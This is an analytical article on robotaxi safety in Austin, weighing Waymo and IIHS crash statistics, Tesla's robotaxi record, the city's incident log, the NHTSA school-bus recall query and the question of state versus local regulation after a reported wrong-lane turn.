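On 9 November, Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA Investigates If Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Running School Bus Stop Signs* that the regulator was examining Waymo's 2025 recall over robotaxis failing to stop for school buses. Claims Journal describes this as a recall query, an inquiry into whether a company's remedy was adequate. The query covers nearly 3,000 cars, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

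That shows the fix was incomplete, but it doesn't prove the fix did nothing. Waymo's fleet was growing, and schools and police may have been watching more closely, so the number of known violations could have risen even if each car had improved.

The query also exposes a weakness in relying on recalls. The company usually describes the defect, writes the new software and reports that the work is done. The regulator may not learn that a fix has failed until the same thing happens again and somebody notices. Around school buses, there are plenty of cameras and drivers to catch repeat failures. If Waymo quietly changed its software after the Austin turn, the public would depend mainly on passengers and other drivers to notice any Waymos still using the wrong lane and report them somewhere other than social media.

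### State or city control

Texas cities may not impose "a franchise or other regulation" on automated vehicles. Austin's police can ticket a Waymo under state traffic law, but the city council can't cap the number of robotaxis, keep them away from schools at pick-up time or require their owners to report standoffs. The City of Austin still quotes an older version of the law on its website, which also banned state agencies from regulating these vehicles. Since 2025, state agencies have been able to regulate automated vehicles as long as they don't discriminate against them.

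There is a good case for leaving the rules to the state. A robotaxi can cross several city limits in one trip, and a service would be hard to run if every suburb of Austin had its own requirements. Few cities employ engineers who can assess a driving system, and a council might overreact to one viral video or use safety rules to protect local taxi firms. A state agency can also see patterns that a city would miss. Houston might treat the Waymo that tried to enter a carpool lane against traffic as a fluke, and Austin might do the same with the standoff.

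One argument for giving Austin more power is that the city already does much of the work of handling robotaxi incidents. Its staff compile the incident log, and its police and firefighters deal with cars that block the road. They can tell the companies what they learn but can't make them act on it. The city is polite about this in public, saying that efforts to improve safety and stop robotaxis from hindering emergency crews are "always welcome". It also can't impose the steering-wheel requirement that its fire chief wants.

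*Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that transport officials in San Diego were more direct, calling for greater local control after California's freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station. They did so even though the state had just shown that it was willing to restrict Waymo, so a stronger state regulator might not satisfy Austin's officials either.

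Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. Either level of government could require both, so public opinion doesn't settle which one should.

A duty to report wrong-way driving and blocked roads would have been more useful than local control. Waymo would have had to tell a public agency about the turn whether or not a passenger posted a photo. Local control would probably not have prevented the standoff, because a city ordinance can't ensure that software selects the correct lane. The legislature could require these reports, and require the state to share them with cities, without letting each city write its own rules for the cars.

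## Judging what the event says about safety

Mandatory reporting of such events would also make it easier to tell how much one wrong-lane turn matters. Without it, people interpret the standoff based on what they already think of robotaxis, and their views differ widely.

### Minor fault or growing pattern

Alvarez says awkward moments "are to be expected" because robotaxis are "still in their early days", and that Waymo's crash record makes them worth supporting. Waymo has not commented on the standoff, but it also uses crash rates to argue that its cars are safe. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, published a study favourable to Waymo in July 2026, company spokesperson Ethan Teicher said in a statement to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it "reinforces the significant safety benefits of the Waymo Driver". Jonathan Adkins,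 who heads the association of state highway safety offices, applied the argument to cases like Dowling's, telling people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles and not by "overreactions caused by a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reports.

Austin officials are more worried. At a joint meeting of two council committees on 29 April 2026, eight weeks after a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, council member Zo Qadri said this was "not a one-off incident". Another member, Paige Ellis, thought a death was only a matter of time, according to The Austin Chronicle. In the press, Futurism grants that Waymo has an "impressive safety record" but lists wrong-way driving, passed school buses and a car that drove into a police standoff. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) links the problems to the company's growth.

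These critics argue that incidents multiply as the fleets grow and that crash figures leave out most of them. Their argument would apply to the November standoff, though none of them was discussing it.

People in Austin could see more stuck Waymos every month even if the average Waymo were improving. Waymo's registered fleet in Texas grew 2.3-fold between late May and mid-November. If its total mileage grew by the same factor, errors per mile would have had to fall 56% to keep the number of incidents level.

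### Waymo's own crash figures

The 95% that Alvarez cites comes from a Waymo data page that compares the company's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles in those cities without a human driver. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

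Waymo compares the crash reports it has to file with NHTSA to police crash records and mileage for human drivers in the same counties. It leaves freeways out of the human data and gives most weight to the areas where its cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. This correction accounts for little of the reduction in injury crashes, which would still be about 74% without it.

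Waymo researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which is sensible because fault is hard to determine and a company would be tempted to judge it in its own favour.

The benchmark is the average for all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so beating it is easier than matching a careful driver. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Because those cars are newer models, the age of human-driven cars doesn't fully explain Waymo's advantage.

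Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to show a difference in deaths alone. Adie Tomer of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, made a stronger claim, telling The Texas Tribune that the fatality rate of self-driving cars "is already much lower". Quartz (2026) cites analysts who also point out that the cars in this data drove only on pre-mapped urban roads.

Waymo reports 21.1 million miles in Austin. Its rates work out to 11 injury crashes over that distance, compared with about 68 for human drivers. It had no serious-injury crashes, which the page gives as a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about 3.6. If Waymo had the same serious-injury crash rate as human drivers, the chance of seeing none would be *e*⁻³·⁶, or about 3%. The zero is therefore decent evidence that Waymo does better than human drivers in Austin, but the injury figures are much stronger evidence.

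### The insurers' study

IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a different comparison in *Rise of the machines*. They started with federal reports on crashes of highly automated cars between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded two with missing descriptions and any that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash. That left 736.

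Most of these were too minor to compare with police records, so the three researchers read the companies' description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two had to agree, and they discussed any crash on which no two did. Only 159 crashes met this test, including the "maybe" cases, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver.

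Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The 95% confidence interval, which shows how far chance could have shifted the result, runs from 60% to 75% lower.

The interval doesn't account for errors of judgement in reading the descriptions, or for differences between the roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human figures also come from whole urban areas, including suburbs that Waymo didn't serve. About half of the Waymos that crashed were empty, which partly explains why injury crashes fell even further, by 81%.

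The study's analysis was independent of Waymo, but Waymo supplied the mileage data. Still, both Waymo and Teoh's team found large reductions using different methods, so the advantage is unlikely to be an artefact of one method.

Austin appears to be the exception. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate there is 4% higher than that of human drivers. Carscoops used this result in its headline, *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin*, though the article mentions the small sample.

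The Austin sample was very small. Waymo had two qualifying crashes there in 555,000 miles, or 3.60 per million miles, compared with 3.48 for human drivers. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate, and with one more, 55% higher. Teoh and colleagues don't give an interval for Austin, but using a standard calculation for rare events (an exact Poisson interval), the 95% interval is 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, or from 87% lower than the human rate to 3.7 times as high.

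The Austin result therefore provides almost no information about safety. Waymo's later figures cover 38 times the distance in the city, so they are a much better guide, even though they come from the company.

### Tesla's crash record

Dowling was riding in a Tesla, and these results don't apply to Tesla's cars. According to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*, the company reported 14 crashes between its robotaxi launch in June 2025 and January 2026, two of them with minor injuries. Audacy later put the total at 15, in a fleet of fewer than 40 cars, most with a safety monitor on board. All of these crashes happened before the Cybercab entered service.

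Both Waymo and Tesla robotaxis have driven on the wrong side of the road. CBS News reports that NHTSA contacted Tesla within weeks of its robotaxi launch about videos of its cars doing this.

Over roughly the same period, Waymo reported 60 crashes in Austin with about 200 driverless cars, according to Government Technology. That is four times Tesla's count, but Waymo's rate per car is slightly lower, at 0.3 crashes against at least 0.38 for Tesla. Neither comparison is fair, because a car that drives all day has far more chances to crash than one that is parked for most of it.

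Crashes per mile would be a better measure. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes an estimate of one Tesla crash every 57,000 miles, or 17.5 per million miles, based on 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles. That is about five times the human rate of 3.48 in Austin. The comparison is uncertain because the Tesla mileage is partly a guess, extrapolated from the roughly 700,000 paid miles the company had reported through November, and because the human rate leaves out minor bumps that Tesla may have had to report.

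Teoh and colleagues kept only 22% of the federal reports they examined. If the same share of Tesla's crashes were serious enough to keep, its rate would be about 3.8 per million, close to the human rate. The true share is probably higher, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial incidents in June 2025, just before Tesla's launch. Tesla may well have done worse than human drivers, but we can't tell from these figures by how much. The crash descriptions would normally settle this, but Tesla has them withheld as confidential.

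The figures also come mostly from cars with an employee on board who could step in. Only miles driven without a monitor are relevant to Dowling's ride, and there were few of them until recently. Electrek reported 380,000 in late July 2026. Human drivers in Austin would be expected to have about 1.3 police-reportable crashes over that distance, so even a record with no crashes would have proved little. At Tesla's mid-October pace of 438,000 miles a week, the expected number at the human rate would reach about 12 in eight weeks. A fair comparison should therefore be possible soon if Tesla releases the mileage and the crash descriptions together.

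### The Austin incident log

Crash studies leave out most of what worries the city's officials, so the officials use the Austin incident log. News outlets have reported the log's total at three points in time, first in Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024).

| Date | Entries since 2023 | What the outlet reported about them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | 73 | 53 about Cruise and 19 about Waymo; nearly 30% near misses; 31 from fire and police officials | Axios |
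| Early March 2026 | 230 | Collisions, near misses, ignored police directions, blocked traffic and other safety concerns | The Texas Tribune |
| 29 April 2026 | 248 | Collisions, near misses, stalled cars and ignored police directions | The Austin Chronicle |

These entries seem to be arriving more slowly, although the Chronicle discusses them under the heading "A Growing Pattern". A running total grows with every new entry, whatever the pace. Dallas Observer's *AI, take the wheel* counted 31 entries for 2026 by mid-May, including two for failing to stop for a school bus's stop arm. Subtracting these 31 from the April total leaves at least 217 entries from before 2026, of which at least 144 arrived after Axios's count in December 2024. That is about 2.6 entries a week between Axios's count and the end of 2025, compared with about 1.6 a week in 2026, when more robotaxis were on the road.

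The cars may have improved, residents may have grown used to robotaxis and stopped calling, or staff may have added some reports late. The log isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, because it records complaints, and nobody knows what fraction of incidents leads to one.

The log can't be used to rank the companies for the same reason. In December 2024, Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had nearly three times as many entries as Waymo, although it had stopped driverless service in October 2023. Its cars may have driven much worse, or they may have driven more in the log's first months. Fleet sizes still differed widely later. *Autonomous Vehicle Update* (Bray, 2025), a presentation to a city commission, put Waymo at more than 100 cars in Austin, Avride at about 40, Tesla and Zoox at about 20 each and Volkswagen's ADMT at about 12. If all five companies' cars drove equally well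 and equally far, Waymo would still receive at least five times as many complaints as Tesla.

Waymos are also easier to recognise because of the sensors on their roofs. A Model Y robotaxi looks much like the thousands of privately owned Teslas in Austin, so a driver stuck behind one might blame a private owner. The City of Austin doesn't check the reports, so two callers could describe the same event differently or name the wrong company.

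The log is more useful for the purposes Bray lists, such as finding where problems recur and giving the companies feedback. Three complaints about the same corner are worth investigating even if one is wrong.

Crash counts without mileage can also mislead in the industry's favour. The Texas Tribune contrasts 15,872 crashes in Travis County in 2024 with two in the city's records that involved a self-driving car. But Waymo's driverless cars covered only 0.006% of the distance that people drove on non-freeway roads in the Austin area that year, and that share of the county's crashes is about one. Test cars with drivers on board added more miles, so two crashes may still be a good result, but comparing the totals doesn't show that. The Tribune also counted crashes in federal reports and found more than two but fewer than two dozen.

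### What a rate of wrong-lane turns would need

Comparing how often Waymos and human drivers turn into the wrong lane requires a complete count of such turns and the number of miles or turns driven, for both. Of these figures, only the mileage is public.

The known cases show how little can be done without the rest. Between December 2025 and Dowling's posts, people in Austin filmed or photographed Waymos apparently on the wrong side of the road, or crossing onto it, at least five times. Only Dowling's is clearly an alleged wrong-lane turn at a light, so this is a generous definition. At its pace in the spring of 2026, Waymo drives about 21 million miles a year in the city. If *g* of the known cases are genuine and a share *s* of all real cases becomes known, the rate per million miles is

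rate = *g* / (*s* × 21)

| Genuine cases, *g* | Share of real cases that becomes known, *s* | Rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | All | 0.14 |
| 5 | All | 0.24 |
| 5 | 1 in 20 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 1 in 100 | 24 |

The highest rate is about 170 times the lowest, and nothing in the public record rules out any of the four.

Viral posts push the estimate up because they can include cases that weren't errors, such as a Waymo passing a parked truck that is out of frame, and can make one event look like several when different outlets retell it. Selection distorts the comparison with human drivers even more. A passenger who films a Waymo in the wrong lane may get a news story, as happened with the February 2026 video Shaikh described, in which a Tesla swerved to avoid a Waymo. Few people would post a video of a human driver making the same mistake, and fewer outlets would cover it.

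Unreported events push the estimate down. Many Waymos drive with nobody inside, so there is often no passenger to take a photo. If a car enters the wrong lane on an empty street at 3 a.m. and corrects itself, there may be no witness, and the company doesn't have to report it.

Nobody seems to have a figure for how often human drivers make the same error. People drove 9.44 billion miles on the Austin area's non-freeway roads in 2024. At 0.24 errors per million miles, the second rate in the table, they would have ended up on the wrong side of the road about 2,250 times, or six times a day. That many errors could plausibly have happened with very few being recorded.

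School buses show why the human figure matters. Austin's school district issued Waymo 25 tickets for illegally passing its buses between August 2025 and early March 2026, but in the January case that the NTSB examined, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus. Travis Pickford of the district's police told the Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". That criticism is fair, because a fleet with shared software ought to learn from one car's mistake. But it doesn't show that a Waymo is more likely than a person to pass a stopped bus, which would require knowing how often each encountered one.

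Waymo could work out its own rate of wrong-lane turns quickly. A rate per turn is more useful than a rate per mile, because a car can't make this error while driving straight. If Waymo checked *n* right turns and found no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To show that its cars err less than once in a million right turns, Waymo would have to check about 3 million without finding an error. If its cars make one right turn per mile, they would make that many in Austin in less than eight weeks.

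The simplest source of data on human drivers would be fixed cameras at a sample of intersections. The cameras would film robotaxis and ordinary cars at the same corners, and the same people could judge both without relying on anyone to post or complain. Measuring rare errors would require a lot of footage, but software could do most of the counting.

### Three kinds of harm

A rate of wrong-lane turns would still count a two-second scare the same as a blocked ambulance. Such a turn can cause at least three kinds of harm, and crash figures cover only part of one of them.

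**Collision risk.** A car facing oncoming traffic can cause a head-on crash, which is usually worse than a scrape. Teoh and colleagues judged five of the six head-on crashes in their data serious enough to report to the police, compared with 22% of all crashes. In ABC7 Los Angeles's coverage of the Waymo on the wrong side of a road in Inglewood, the driver who filmed it said he had feared a serious crash. No crash happened, so the event doesn't count toward any crash rate.

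Waymo's record is also least impressive for this type of crash, the head-on collision. At intersections, its cars had 12 crashes in which an airbag deployed, where human drivers would have had 241. Its cars had nine such crashes that were head-on, where human drivers would have had 13, a difference small enough to be chance. Teoh and colleagues found a head-on rate 55% lower than that of human drivers, but they had only three crashes to work from, and their interval ran from 86% lower to 38% higher.

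The reduction in head-on crashes may be so small because even a careful car can be hit by someone who drifts over the centre line. It doesn't mean that Waymos often cause these crashes. In the insurers' study, the automated car was not the main contributor to any of the five serious head-on crashes. That is reassuring about wrong-lane turns up to the end of 2024, but five crashes is a small sample, and Waymo's fleet has grown greatly since then.

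Waymo's comparison also counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, so it would miss a crash in which a Waymo in the wrong lane made another driver swerve into a pole. The human figures leave out such crashes too, so the omission doesn't obviously favour either side, but wrong-lane driving is especially likely to cause them.

**Delay to others.** The standoff belongs in this category. Waymo's figures include crashes in which someone hits a stopped Waymo, but not the time people lose waiting behind one. For example, they exclude the delay to the woman in Wilson's article, who was stuck behind two Waymos at a traffic light for between 20 and 50 minutes.

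In principle, delay is easy to measure by multiplying the number of vehicles held up by the minutes each one waits. If the Austin cars had held up ten others for ten minutes, the total delay would have been 100 vehicle-minutes. A delay of that size is annoying but hardly a safety problem, and human drivers cause far more delay by crashing. A company whose cars crash less could easily save more time than its stuck cars waste, but nobody has published the durations needed to check this.

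A ten-minute standoff like this one could be fatal if it held up an ambulance. On the night of the shooting in March, one Waymo blocked an ambulance, and the Austin Chronicle reports that firefighters also found four or five Waymos backed up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances stuck behind them. Fire and police crews tried hand signals for several minutes, but the cars moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote staff. In October 2025, a Waymo backed over a hose line at a fire and got stuck when the hose filled with water.

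If someone died because of a delay like these, the death wouldn't be counted as a Waymo crash, so the critics are right that the crash figures miss something serious. But the critics don't have a rate for these blockages either, and human drivers also block ambulances by double-parking or failing to pull over. Emergency services could record how long each blockage lasts and whether the vehicle had a driver. Those records would be a far better basis for Ellis's warning than a total of unverified complaints.

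Dowling doesn't mention any emergency vehicle. If his description is right, the collision risk on 3 November lasted from the turn until the two cars stopped, and the standoff after that only caused delay.
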